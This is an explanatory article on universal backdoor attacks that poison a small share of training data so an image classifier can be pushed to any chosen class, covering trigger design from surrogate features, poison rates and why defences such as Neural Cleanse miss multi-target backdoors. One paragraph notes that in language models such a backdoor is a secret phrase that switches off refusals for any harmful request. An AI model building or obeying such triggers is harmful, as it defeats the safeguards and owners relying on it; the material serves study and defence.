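# Universal backdoor attacks: controlling every class of an image classifier with little poisoned data

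## Backdoors planted through training data

A universal backdoor is a hidden behaviour in an image classifier that lets an attacker make the model assign any picture to any class they choose. Suppose a company trains a classifier on photographs from the web, and someone has tampered with a few of them. The finished model labels a photo of a goldfish "goldfish", but if the attacker stamps a small black-and-white grid on the corner of the photo, the output becomes "school bus". A slightly different grid changes it to "tennis ball", and every other class has its own grid too. The model does as well on pictures without a grid as one trained on untouched data, so its owner has no obvious reason to suspect anything.

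Schneider, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023), in *Universal Backdoor Attacks*, planted such a backdoor in a model with 1,000 classes by altering 2,000 training images, 0.16% of the total. The right grid then made the model predict the attacker's chosen class 80.1% of the time, averaged over the classes. The attack used two altered images per class, whereas earlier attacks typically needed hundreds to target a single class.

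### The classifier and its training data

An image classifier of this kind has two parts. The first and much larger part, the feature extractor, turns the pixels into a list of numbers called features. The second is a single final layer that holds one weight per feature for each class. To score a class, this layer multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the products. The classifier outputs the class with the highest score. Because the scores are linear in the features, the boundary between any two classes is flat in the space of features.

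A trigger, the signal that activates a backdoor, moves an image's features across those boundaries. In *IU*, the second universal attack covered here, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe each trigger by the average shift it causes in the features. Say the goldfish photo scores 9 for "goldfish" and 4 for "school bus". The trigger has to raise the bus score by more than 5 relative to the goldfish score, and also put it above the scores of the other 998 classes. The final layer then picks the highest score, as it does for any image. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) describes the same process in terms of regions, where one part of feature space belongs to the target class (the class the attacker wants) and a model trained on poisoned data sends triggered images there whatever they depict.

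Both sets of weights come from training. A program runs labelled images through the network and computes a loss, which is large when the scores favour a class other than the image's label. The program has no other standard of correctness than these labels. It adjusts the weights to reduce the loss and repeats the process over many passes through the data, called epochs.

Researchers usually test these attacks on ImageNet-1K, a set of about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes from the competition described in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). According to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), the makers of the larger ImageNet collection took candidate pictures from Flickr search results, and about 49,000 online workers labelled them. The victim model is usually a ResNet, a design from *Deep Residual Learning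 for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015). Its layers learn corrections to their input, which makes very deep networks easier to train.

### The attack with one target

The classic attack comes from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which first tried it on handwritten digits. The attacker picks training images at random, say some 7s, and adds a fixed pattern to a copy of each. In the simplest version, the pattern is one bright pixel in the bottom right corner, where ordinary digit images are always dark. The attacker labels every altered copy "3" and adds the copies to the training set. After training, anyone who knows about the pixel can add it to an image of a 7 to make the classifier label it a 3.

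Gu and colleagues tested this attack on all 90 ordered pairs of digits. Error on ordinary digits was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than for a network trained on clean data, and at most 0.09% of the triggered digits were not classified as the target digit. They also attacked a classifier of American road signs, using a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note as the trigger, and the model classified 90% of marked stop signs as speed-limit signs. When they photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it stuck on it, the model labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

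NIST (2025), the US standards agency, lists BadNets as the first backdoor poisoning attack, but BadNets assumed a strong attacker, one to whom the victim had outsourced training. In some of the digit runs, Gu and colleagues had to change the training settings to make the attack work. They also used a lot of poisoned data. They note that the digit attack works even when triggered images make up 10% of the training set, which they treat as a small share.

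Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) showed in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* that an outsider who touches only a tiny part of the data can do the same, at least in face recognition. They assumed an attacker who knows neither the model nor the rest of the training data. They blended a faint pattern, such as a cartoon of Hello Kitty, into whole photographs and labeled them all as one person. With 115 such images added to a training set of around 600,000, the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time.

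### Why the model learns the trigger

Training minimises the sum of the loss on the clean images and the loss on the poisoned ones, as described in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021). The training program cannot tell the two parts apart. The loss on the poisoned images is easy to reduce because the trigger looks much the same every time, whereas goldfish, for example, vary in pose, lighting and background. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) connects this to "simplicity bias", the tendency of neural networks to fit simple cues before complex ones.

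Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, measured how easily a network learns a backdoor. They poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, with each of nine attacks in turn, and tracked the loss on clean and poisoned images separately. The loss fell much faster on the poisoned images in all nine cases, and in six of them it was almost zero after two epochs. But 10% is about sixty times the poisoning rate in the Schneider attack, and Li and colleagues found that the loss on poisoned images falls faster with more poison, so the gap between clean and poisoned images is probably smaller at low rates.

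In the road-sign model, training on the poisoned data produced neurons that detect the sticker. Gu and colleagues found three groups of them, late in the feature extractor, that were active only when the sticker was in the picture.

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, exactly solve a simple case with two classes, one trigger and a single artificial neuron. If the model's features stay fixed during training, the required trigger strength grows as the inverse square root of the poisoned share, but if the features can adapt, it grows only as the inverse fourth root. Cutting the poison a hundredfold therefore requires a trigger ten times stronger with fixed features and about 3.2 times stronger with adapting ones. Adapting features allow a weaker trigger because the poison creates a detector for it. The detector's weight and its response to a triggered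 input each grow with the square of the trigger's strength, so its effect on the final decision grows with the fourth power. On artificial data matched to the statistics of handwritten digits, with 1% of one class poisoned, the attack succeeded 97% of the time with adapting features and 15% with fixed ones.

A one-neuron model is much simpler than a ResNet, and this one doesn't cover the case of a thousand triggers at once. But Seddik and Seddik found an effect in the same direction when they trained a full network both ways.

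Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, go further and argue that a trigger is just another feature of the data. They pasted hats onto cat pictures in ImageNet without changing the labels, and the trained model became more likely to predict "cat" when a hat appeared. They also found a backdoor that nobody had planted. Adding a tennis ball to an unrelated picture can be enough to make an ordinary ImageNet model output "tennis ball". On this view, a model that learns a trigger is working normally, because a grid that always appears with the label "school bus" is good evidence for that label, at least within the training set.

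### What the tests measure

Owners usually check a new model by measuring its accuracy on held-out images. Those images carry no trigger, so they don't activate the backdoor, and the accuracy looks normal. In the experiments of Schneider and colleagues, a ResNet-18 (the 18-layer version) trained on clean ImageNet-1K classified 68.49% of the validation images correctly, while their twelve backdoored models scored between 68.51% and 69.78%. Differences of this size could well be chance variation between training runs, so they don't show that poison improves a model, but an owner would see nothing wrong. The miniature model of Seddik and Seddik may explain why. In it, a little poison shifts the decision in favour of one clean class and against the other by equal amounts. The two effects on average accuracy cancel, except for a remainder that shrinks with the square of the poisoned share.

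An invented example illustrates the three quantities that describe an attack. An attacker alters 50 of the 10,000 images in a ten-class training set, so the poison rate, the poisoned share of the whole set, is 0.5%. The trained model correctly classifies 920 of 1,000 ordinary test images, 100 per class, so its clean accuracy is 92%. The attacker then adds the trigger for "cat" to the 900 test images of other classes, and the model labels 810 of them "cat", so the attack success rate (ASR) for that class is 90%. A universal backdoor has a trigger for every class, and its ASR is the average across classes. If the other nine triggers work 60% of the time, the overall ASR is 63%.

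Definitions of ASR differ slightly. Guo and colleagues leave out test images that already belong to the target class, as in the example, while the formulas of Schneider and colleagues and of Lin and colleagues count every image. The difference is small with 1,000 classes, but it affects the score of a failed attack. If every image counts, a model that ignores triggers has an average ASR of 0.1%, because it assigns each image the same class whatever the trigger, and that class is the target of exactly one of the 1,000 triggers. An ASR of 0.1% on ImageNet-1K therefore means that the attack has failed completely.

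### Labels and patterns

In all the deliberate attacks described so far except the one with hats, the attacker changes labels as well as images. This ties a trigger directly to a class, but anyone who looks at a poisoned sample can see the wrong label, such as "school bus" on a picture of a goldfish. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) describes such samples as often the easiest to detect.

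Clean-label attacks keep the labels correct, so a model can learn to classify a picture of a bus from the bus itself and ignore the trigger. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) addressed this by distorting the images so that they still look right to a person but are hard for a model to classify, which makes the trigger easier to learn from. According to NIST, clean-label attacks usually need more poisoned samples but assume a more realistic attacker. *Narcissus* (2022) reports one exception to the need for more samples, a clean-label attack on one target class that poisons only 0.05% of the training set. Both universal attacks, the Schneider attack and IU, change the labels.

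Triggers also differ in where they sit. A patch trigger replaces the pixels in one small area, like the bright pixel in BadNets; the grids of Schneider and colleagues cover 3.8% of the image. A blend trigger goes over the whole picture faintly, by the formula that Chen and colleagues introduced:

new pixel = α × pattern pixel + (1 − α) × original pixel

The number α is the blend ratio. At 0.2, the value Schneider and colleagues use, an original pixel of brightness 100 under a pattern pixel of brightness 200 becomes 120. A lower ratio makes the pattern harder to notice, but Chen and colleagues found that the attack succeeds more often when the images shown to the finished model have a higher ratio. They point out that the attacker can poison the training data with a faint pattern and use a stronger one when attacking the trained model.

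### The attacker in the universal attacks

Schneider and colleagues assume a victim who trains a model from scratch on images scraped from the web. The attacker has access to the labelled dataset and can change both the image and the label of some chosen samples. The attacker cannot see the victim's model or interfere with its training, and instead designs the triggers using the features of a surrogate, a publicly available classifier. Lin and colleagues make the same assumptions and state that the attacker does not know the victim's architecture or training algorithm. Each attack also requires the attacker to be able to add a trigger to images that the trained model later receives.

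This attacker is weaker than the one in BadNets, who ran the training, and stronger than the one in Chen and colleagues' work, who never saw the data. Whether anyone could get this kind of access to a real dataset is a separate question. In their main ImageNet-1K tests, both teams used a public ResNet-18 already trained on ImageNet as the surrogate and attacked another ResNet-18. The surrogate therefore had the same architecture as the victim and had learned the same classes, although the attacker is supposed to know nothing about the victim's architecture. Schneider and colleagues list access to a "similarly accurate" surrogate among the limitations of their method.

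## How single-target, multi-target and universal backdoors differ

The BadNets attacker chose the digit 3 before training and could get only a 3 from the trigger afterwards. Many later attacks have several target classes, but this doesn't always give the attacker more choice. A useful way to compare them is by how many different outputs an attacker can get from a single image after training.

### Who picks the class

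Doan, Lao and Li (2022), in *Marksman Backdoor*, write the main kinds of attack as short formulas. Let f be the trained model, x an image, y its true class, K the number of classes, and T(x) the image with the trigger added. An all-to-one attack, which is another name for a single-target backdoor, satisfies

f(T(x)) = ŷ

where ŷ is one class that the attacker fixed before training. In an all-to-all attack, the output depends on the true class, usually by the rule

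f(T(x)) = (y + 1) mod K

A backdoor can make the model classify each triggered image as the next class in the list, and images from the last class as the first. CIFAR-10 numbers its classes from 0 to 9: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship, truck. The model would then classify a triggered airplane as an automobile, a cat as a deer, and a truck as an airplane.

An all-to-all attack targets all ten classes with a single trigger, and the class of the original image determines the result. Despite the name, the attacker can't choose freely among the classes for a given image. With a photo of a cat, the attacker can get only "deer", by adding the trigger, or "cat", by leaving it off. Getting "airplane" takes a photo of a truck. When using the backdoor, an all-to-all attacker therefore has no more choice than an all-to-one attacker.

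A universal backdoor gives the trigger function a second input, the class c that the attacker wants:

f(T(c, x)) = c for every class c and every image x

Now the cat photo can become a deer, an airplane or any other class, depending on which trigger the attacker adds.

Some attacks let the attacker choose among a few target classes fixed in advance. One-to-N, which Xue and colleagues published in 2020, has a separate trigger for each of N targets. *M-to-N Backdoor Paradigm* (Hou, Hua and colleagues, 2022) describes these triggers as different strengths of pixel change inside a small square in the bottom right corner. In *Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2022), the attacker hides the trigger in the red, green or blue channel of the image, and the channel selects the target, so there can be at most three targets. In *T-Backdoor* (2026), which covers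 networks that process streams of brief pulses, one trigger selects the target by the length of a delay. With 20% of the training data poisoned, this trigger worked more than 99% of the time for up to five targets.

Hou and colleagues' M-to-N attack gives each of the N targets M interchangeable triggers, so if a defender destroys one, the others still work. In their example, a thief who wants to enter several managers' offices in a company with face-recognition doors has to pass as a different person at each door. The triggers are greyscale pictures from the target class, which a separate network hides inside other images. With up to five targets and ten triggers per target, the attack succeeded at least 93.6% of the time on three small datasets.

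A "multi-trigger" attack may have just one target. *Lightweight Spectral Subspace Filtering for Trojan-Resilient AI Inference Engines* (2026) defines it as a set of triggers that all lead to the same class. The extra triggers make the backdoor harder to remove, but the attacker can still force only that one class.

Adding targets usually lowers the success rate. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Approach for Trojan Attack in Deep Neural Networks*, Tang, Du and colleagues (2020) repeated the BadNets attack with increasing numbers of targets on GTSRB, a dataset of German road signs in 43 classes. Success was 97.4% with one target, 96.5% with two, 67.8% with four and 52.3% with eight, while the loss of clean accuracy grew from 0.3 to 2.4 points. They suspect that the amount of poisoned data causes the drop, since their version of BadNets uses a fifth of the training data for a single target. The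 drop also occurs outside image classification. In *Multi-Target Backdoor Attacks Against Speaker Recognition* (2025), average success fell from 97.5% with one target speaker to 66.0% with fifty, and the rates for individual speakers ranged from 50% to 93%.

M-to-N's success rate fell very little between one target and five, so the decline isn't inevitable. Hou and colleagues also reimplemented One-to-N with four targets, and it reached 87.4% on CIFAR-10 and 76.3% on the road signs, compared with 99.7% and 99.9% for M-to-N. They didn't have access to the original code, so their version may be weaker than the original.

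### All-to-X: many targets, one trigger

In *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025) studied the range between all-to-one and all-to-all attacks. Their attacker has a single trigger, sorts the K classes into X groups before training and gives each group its own target. The model classifies a triggered image of true class y as G(y), where G is the attacker's table matching each class to its target. X = 1 gives the all-to-one attack and X = K gives all-to-all. For every X, the table is fixed before training, so the attacker cannot choose a different target for an image at the time of use.

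Wang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-10, with a white square of 3 × 3 pixels as the trigger, and repeated each run five times. At a poison rate of 0.2%, or 100 of the 50,000 training images, the attack succeeded 87.8% of the time with one target, 50.7% with five and 43.8% with ten. More targets make the task harder to learn. With one target, the model only has to detect the square, but with ten it also has to identify what the picture shows and then output a different class according to the table.

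Earlier attackers filled in this table at random or with the next-class rule. Wang and colleagues suspected that a better table would be easier to learn, and they built one in two steps.

The first step puts similar classes in the same group. The attacker trains a surrogate model on the dataset and averages its features over all the images of each class, which gives one point per class. The distance between two classes is the ordinary straight-line distance between their points:

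d(i, j) = ‖P(i) − P(j)‖

K-means, a standard clustering method, then sorts the points into X groups. Separating a group of cats and dogs from the other classes takes a simpler boundary than separating a group of dogs and trucks, so the model has less to learn.

The second step gives each group a distant target. If the target is close to the group, their features overlap and interfere with each other during training. The attacker therefore looks for the table G that maximises the total distance

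Σ d(j, G(j)), summed over all classes j

with the same target for all classes in a group and a different target for each group. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for finding the best pairing between two sets, solves this quickly. With two targets, the result on CIFAR-10 was to send cats, dogs and frogs to "truck" and everything else to "dog". With ten targets, cats became ships, dogs became airplanes, and frogs and horses swapped places.

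Averaged over a range of poison rates, the new tables raised attack success on CIFAR-10 by 5.2 points with 2 targets, 9.2 with 5 and 5.8 with 10. The gains were larger on datasets with more classes, where a random table is unlikely to be a good one. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, they were 25.8 points with 10 targets, 17.5 with 50 and 5.7 with 100. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, they were 22.0 points with 20 targets, 14.0 with 100 and 6.4 with 200. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed within half a point of an unpoisoned model's. But a good table can't make up for too little poison. At a poison rate of 0.5% on Tiny-ImageNet, neither the old tables nor the new ones worked.

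Grouping matters most when there are few targets. On CIFAR-100 with 20 targets, using random groups led to a drop of 23.8 points, while using random targets led to a drop of only 0.8. With 100 targets, each class is its own group, so only the choice of targets matters, and choosing them randomly led to a drop of 7.1 points. Wang and colleagues also looked for a direct link between distance and success across many random all-to-all tables. The correlation was 0.42, which they describe as not statistically significant.

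The surrogate didn't have to match the victim model. When Wang and colleagues changed the surrogate's architecture or training method, attack success on CIFAR-10 with five targets changed by at most 3.3 points. This gives some support to planning an attack from a public model, as Schneider and colleagues do when they derive a code for each class from a surrogate's features. But an all-to-X table needs only rough distances between classes, so the result may not hold for other uses of a surrogate.

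### Why defences lose track of all-to-X

Wang and colleagues tested six defences on the older all-to-X attacks, with random or next-class tables, at a poison rate of 5%. With a single target, all six cut the attack success rate from 97.4% to about 12% or less. With two or more targets, it stayed above 70% in half of the settings.

Each defence relies on a side effect of the backdoor that is strong when there is one target. Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest pattern that sends images to each class and flags any class whose pattern is unusually small. The target class stood out clearly when there was only one, but with more targets the patterns were about the same size for every class, and Neural Cleanse classified the model as clean. Li and colleagues' Anti-Backdoor Learning picks out training images whose loss falls unusually fast, and the Victim and the Beneficiary method relies on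 the same signal. With ten targets, however, poisoned images had a higher loss than clean ones early in training.

Two other defences check whether the prediction changes when something is amplified: parts of the model in IBD, and the input's pixel values in SCALE-UP. If the backdoor has one target, the prediction for a triggered image barely changes. Wang and colleagues tested this for IBD and found that with more targets the prediction becomes unstable, as it is for clean images. The sixth defence, Fine-Pruning, removes neurons that ordinary images don't activate. An all-to-X model first has to recognise what a triggered image shows, and it uses its ordinary neurons for that, so there is little for pruning to remove.

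The trend is clearest with the IBD defence, after which the attack still succeeded 5.9% of the time with two targets, 43.0% with five, 51.6% with eight and 72.5% with ten. The results for five and eight targets varied widely between runs.

Anti-Backdoor Learning was a clear exception in the tests at lower poison rates. At 0.2%, it held attack success below 4% for every number of targets, with both the old and the new tables. At 0.6%, the improved attack with ten targets succeeded 61.7% of the time. For this defence, the amount of poison mattered at least as much as the number of targets.

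An attack with many targets can still fail against these defences. Wang and colleagues also ran IBD against One-to-N, whose success fell below 40% with two, five, eight and ten targets. They explain that One-to-N is in effect several single-target backdoors in one model, and that the model overfits to each trigger as it would to a single one. All-to-X is harder to detect because its output depends on what the picture shows. A universal backdoor is more like One-to-N, since each of its triggers sends every image to one class, so the all-to-X results are poor evidence that it would escape the same defences.

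Attacking more target classes can make a backdoor easier to detect. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026) scores detectors by Youden's J, the share of backdoored models they catch minus the share of clean models they wrongly flag. The detector scored a perfect 1.00 on CIFAR-10 models with all ten classes under attack, compared with 0.86 in a similar test where each model had at most one backdoor.

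### Marksman: free choice for an attacker who runs the training

Marksman, the attack of Doan and colleagues, is a universal backdoor, but it assumes a powerful attacker, one who trains the model and then delivers it to the victim. In place of fixed patterns, it uses a second network, the trigger generator g, which takes an image and a class and produces a faint pattern for that combination:

T(c, x) = x + g(c, x), where no pixel changes by more than ε

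Doan and colleagues set ε to 0.05, which is 5% of the brightness range if pixel values run from 0 to 1. The original and altered pictures look the same to a person.

The generator and the classifier train together. At each step, the training program makes triggered copies of a batch of images, each with a target other than its true class. It then adjusts the classifier to give the correct label for the clean images and the target for the triggered ones. It also adjusts the generator so that its patterns push the current classifier harder towards the targets. An extra term in the generator's loss favours larger patterns, within the limit ε, which spreads them over the whole image. Constant changes to the generator slowed training, so the program updates the version that makes the classifier's triggers only once every several steps, for example once per epoch.

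For comparison, Doan and colleagues adapted BadNets by giving each class its own patch. The table shows the attack success rates, excluding tests in which the target was already the true class.

| Dataset | Classes | Marksman, 10% poison | Separate patches, 10% poison | Separate patches, 50% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 10 | 100% | 29.8% | 99.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 100% | 48.7% | 99.0% |
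| GTSRB (road signs) | 43 | 99.7% | 37.6% | 99.3% |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 99.9% | 0.3% | 95.1% |

The 0.3% on TinyImageNet is a complete failure, since a model unaffected by the triggers would score about 0.2% through its ordinary mistakes. Separate patches worked at 50% poison, but they lowered clean accuracy by 5.2 points on TinyImageNet and 5.8 on CIFAR-10. Marksman at 10% poison reduced it by at most one point on any dataset. Separate triggers made with reflections and with slight image warping reached 13.7% and 37.6% on TinyImageNet at 10% poison.

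Separate patches do not always need this much poison. Poisoning 10% of TinyImageNet means about 50 poisoned images per class, but the random-trigger baseline of Schneider and colleagues, which also gives each class an unrelated patch, reached 100% on ImageNet-1K with only eight per class. The datasets, image sizes and training settings all differ, and no experiment isolates the cause.

Doan and colleagues tried six defences on Marksman. Neural Cleanse flagged none of the models. STRIP flags an input if the prediction stays the same when the input is mixed with other images, and Spectral Signature looks for outliers among the features. Neither could separate triggered images from clean ones. Fine-Pruning reduced clean accuracy more than attack success. Neural Attention Distillation, which retrains the model to imitate a cleaned-up copy of itself, cut attack success on CIFAR-10 to 6.9%, but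 clean accuracy fell to 36.5%, leaving the model of little use.

The sixth defence, Adversarial Neuron Pruning, removes neurons that are unusually sensitive to small disturbances. Doan and colleagues conclude that it is ineffective and that it reduces clean accuracy more than it reduces the attack's success, but in their own results the attack's success fell more. On CIFAR-10, success fell from 100% to 64.7% and clean accuracy by less than a point. On the road signs, success fell from over 99% to 65.1%, and clean accuracy from about 98% to 89%. The defence was partly effective, although an attack that works two times in three is still serious. Doan and colleagues also acknowledge that existing defences are not a fair test of this kind of attack, since none of them targets it.

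Doan and colleagues also tested the attack without controlling the victim's training. They froze a trained generator, used it to poison data and trained new classifiers on that data from scratch. The attack succeeded 99.1% to 100% of the time on CIFAR-10 and the road signs, even when the new classifier had a different architecture from the one trained alongside the generator. This contradicts Hou and colleagues, who describe Marksman's transfer between architectures as limited. But Doan and colleagues don't state the poison rate for this experiment, and they didn't repeat it on TinyImageNet.

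### Poison rates, attacker powers and the claim to be first

Marksman's poisoning rate is 10%, while Schneider and colleagues used 0.16% to 0.62% on ImageNet-1K. On that dataset, 10% would be 128,000 images, compared with 2,000 for their smallest attack. An attacker who runs the training has little reason to limit the number of poisoned images, because the victim receives only the finished model. An attacker who tampers with data that someone else will collect has much more reason to, because every poisoned image has to get into the dataset. Doan and colleagues tested Marksman at rates from 5% to 50%, and its performance below 1% is unknown.

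To use the backdoor, a Marksman attacker has to run the generator on each picture and alter its pixels digitally before it reaches the classifier. In the Schneider attack, the same pattern for a given class works on every picture.

Two papers from 2020 described backdoors with every class as a target. Marksman, which appeared in October 2022, can also send any input to any class, and Doan and colleagues claim it was the first attack to do so. More than a year later, Schneider and colleagues called such attacks "many-to-many" backdoors and claimed to be the first to study them. They cite none of the three earlier papers.

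The attack by Tang and colleagues uses no poisoned data, but the attacker must be able to modify the model. The attacker adds a network of 32 neurons to a trained model. This network reads a patch of 4 × 4 pixels and recognises patterns with five black and eleven white pixels. There are 4,368 such patterns, more than enough for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. If the network detects one, its output overrides the model's, and otherwise it outputs zeros. The attack succeeded 100% of the time on all 1,000 classes.

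The other is from *Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* by Salem, Wen and colleagues (2020). In the simplest version, the trigger is a patch of random noise, and its position in the image determines the class. In the most advanced version, a network generates a patch for whichever class the attacker requests, so patches for different classes can share positions. The attacks succeeded close to 100% of the time on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of celebrity faces in eight classes. The attacker normally controls the training, but Salem and colleagues also tested an attacker who can only poison the data. They used generators trained on CIFAR-10 to poison about 10% of MNIST and report a 100% success rate.

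Later in their paper, Schneider and colleagues narrow the claim and say they are the first to target every class "in the data poisoning setting". This is more accurate but still too broad, because Salem and colleagues ran an experiment on MNIST, and Doan and colleagues tested their attack by training new classifiers on poisoned data. The table lists what each team needed.

| Work | What the attacker controls | Target classes | Poison rate |
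|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | The finished model | Up to 1,283 | None |
| Salem and colleagues, main method | Training | Up to 10 | 30% for full success on MNIST |
| Salem and colleagues, data only | Training data | 10 | About 10% |
| Doan and colleagues, main method | Training | Up to 200 | 5% to 50% |
| Doan and colleagues, new classifiers | Training data | Up to 43 | Not stated |
| Schneider and colleagues | Training data | 1,000 to 6,000 | 0.15% to 0.62% |

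The claim does hold against these three papers in a narrower setting, where the attacker can only poison the data, the classifier has at least a thousand classes, and the poison rate is below 1%. None of the three papers combines these conditions, which are the ones that matter for a model trained on images from the web.

### Other meanings of "universal"

Other researchers define "universal" differently. Tang and colleagues call an attack universal if its trigger works on every input. By that definition, BadNets is universal even though it has a single target.

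Adversarial examples are inputs altered to fool a model that nobody has poisoned. In research on them, a universal perturbation is a single pattern that makes such a model misclassify most images. The attacker finds this pattern after training by exploiting weaknesses the model already has. Schneider and colleagues argue that defences against adversarial perturbations don't stop their attack, because its triggers work only through what the model learned from the poison. The distinction is less clear for Marksman. Doan and colleagues suspect that its generator learns something close to adversarial examples, which would explain why its triggers also work with other models.

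For language models, a universal backdoor usually means a secret word or phrase that makes a poisoned model comply with any harmful request. Whatever the attacker requests, the trigger has the same effect of switching off the model's refusals. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from rewards, "universal" can describe an attack method that works across tasks, even if it doesn't let the attacker choose between outcomes.

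## Building a trigger for every class

Marksman's triggers come from a network that trains alongside the classifier, so the two can adapt to each other. An attacker who can only poison data has to prepare all 1,000 triggers before the victim starts training. At the lowest poison rate in the Schneider attack, each trigger appears in just two training images.

That is very little training data for learning a pattern unrelated to any other, so the triggers share parts. In the patch version, each trigger is a grid of 30 black or white squares. Similar classes get similar grids, so a poisoned image labelled "lorry" also helps the model learn the trigger for "bus". The colours of the squares come from the class code, a string of 30 bits that the attacker calculates from a surrogate model.

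### Reading the surrogate's features

Schneider and colleagues run 25 labelled images from each class, or 25,000 in total for ImageNet-1K, through the surrogate. They ignore its predictions and keep the features (512 per image for a ResNet-18).

They also attacked models with 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 classes, using the largest classes in the full ImageNet collection. No public classifier existed for exactly those classes, so they used CLIP as the surrogate. CLIP is trained to match pictures with captions and can sort pictures into any list of named classes without further training. The victim was a ResNet-101, whose architecture is quite different from the CLIP model's. The attack still did far better than random triggers on 4,000 classes, which suggests that the surrogate doesn't need the same architecture as the victim.

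Schneider and colleagues compress the 512 features to 30 numbers before encoding them. The simplest code would have one bit, and so one square of 8 by 8 pixels, for each feature. Those 512 squares would fill about 65% of a standard 224 by 224 pixel image, and many of the features would add little information about the class.

### What linear discriminant analysis keeps

They do this with linear discriminant analysis (LDA), a method that goes back to the statistician Ronald Fisher in 1936. LDA looks for directions in feature space, each of them a weighted sum of the original features, along which the classes lie far apart compared with the spread of the images inside each class. For a single direction, it maximises

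separation = variance of the class averages ÷ variance of the images within a class

Suppose one direction tracks how green a picture is. Pictures of frogs often include leaves, so they are greener on average than pictures of lorries. The class averages have a variance of 4, but pictures within a class have a variance of 16, so the separation is only 4/16 = 0.25. Another direction tracks fur. Its class averages have a variance of 1 and pictures within a class have a variance of 0.25, so the separation is 1/0.25 = 4. LDA would keep fur because its separation is higher, while a method that ignored the labels and looked for the most overall variation would keep greenness.

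*Linear and Quadratic Discriminant Analysis*, part of the guide to the machine-learning library scikit-learn, describes the two steps of the calculation when there are many features. LDA first rescales the feature space so that images spread equally in every direction around their class average. It then finds the directions in the rescaled space along which the class averages vary most and discards the others. The attacker chooses how many directions to keep.

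LDA assumes the spread has the same shape in every class. This probably isn't exactly true of photographs, but it explains why so few images per class are enough. Twenty-five images are too few to determine how one class spreads out in 512 dimensions, but LDA makes a single shared estimate from all 25,000 images.

The number of directions is always smaller than the number of classes, because two averages lie on a line, three on a plane, and so on. With 1,000 classes, 30 directions are easily available. On a dataset with ten classes, a code could have at most nine bits.

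LDA suits the attack because the victim's final layer also separates classes with flat boundaries in feature space. If the victim arranges the classes roughly as the surrogate does, its final layer can use the LDA directions to tell groups of classes apart. Tying a square to such a direction gives the model a simple rule to learn, such as shifting the features towards the animals when the square is black.

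### From averages to bits

After the compression, each of the 25,000 images is a list of 30 numbers. The attacker averages the lists for each class, which gives 1,000 class averages, and then averages those to find the centre. Every class counts equally towards the centre. The code follows from comparing each class average with the centre, one dimension at a time:

bit i of class y = 1 if M(y, i) > c(i), and 0 otherwise

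M(y, i) is the average of class y in dimension i, and c(i) is the centre in that dimension. An invented example with four classes and three dimensions shows the result.

| Class | Class average | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | (2, 1, −1) | 110 |
| Tiger | (2, −1, −1) | 100 |
| Lorry | (−2, 1, 1) | 011 |
| Bus | (−2, −1, 1) | 001 |

The numbers in each dimension add up to zero, so the centre is (0, 0, 0) and each bit depends only on whether the number is positive. Cat and tiger differ in one of the three bits, as do lorry and bus, while cat and bus differ in all three. The codes therefore roughly preserve the distances between the classes.

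Strecha, Bronstein and colleagues used the same kind of compression in *LDAHash*, well before this attack. They applied LDA and then a threshold to descriptors, which are lists of numbers that summarise a small area of a photo so that a program can find the same spot in another photo. Codes of 64 or 128 bits matched spots better than the original descriptors, which were 10 to 20 times longer, so a short string of bits can keep much of the useful information about similarity. However, they searched for the best threshold for each bit, whereas the Schneider attack always uses the centre.

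Each bit records which side of the centre a class is on, but not how far away it is. An average of 0.01 gives the same bit as an average of 3 and the opposite bit to −0.01, so some bits are close to arbitrary. The usual form of LDA scales each dimension so that the images of a class have a standard deviation of 1, so an average over 25 images is typically off by 1/√25, or 0.2. If a class's true average is within about 0.2 of the centre, a different sample of images could easily change its bit.

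This means that two classes share some bits by chance, but the trigger still works because the attacker calculates the code once and uses it for both the poisoned images and the later attack.

### From code to poisoned image

The method works with any kind of trigger that can carry a string of bits. Schneider and colleagues tried two.

In the patch trigger, each bit is an 8 by 8 pixel square, black for one value and white for the other. The attacker stamps the grid of squares on the top left corner of the image. Thirty squares cover 3.8% of a 224 by 224 image. If black stands for 1 in the toy example, the trigger for "cat" is black, black, white, and the trigger for "tiger" is black, white, white.

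For the blend trigger, the attacker divides the whole image into 30 rectangles and tints each with one of two colours according to its bit. With black and white and the blend ratio of 0.2, the two values of a bit differ by 51 brightness levels at any pixel, compared with 255 in the patch. Each rectangle has about 26 times as many pixels as a patch square, but the model has to detect the tint against the photo underneath. Schneider and colleagues found that the patch worked better throughout.

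Neither trigger looks like its target class. The grid for "cat", for example, contains no fur or whiskers. The method also does nothing to make the surrogate respond to the grid, since it stops using the surrogate once the codes are ready.

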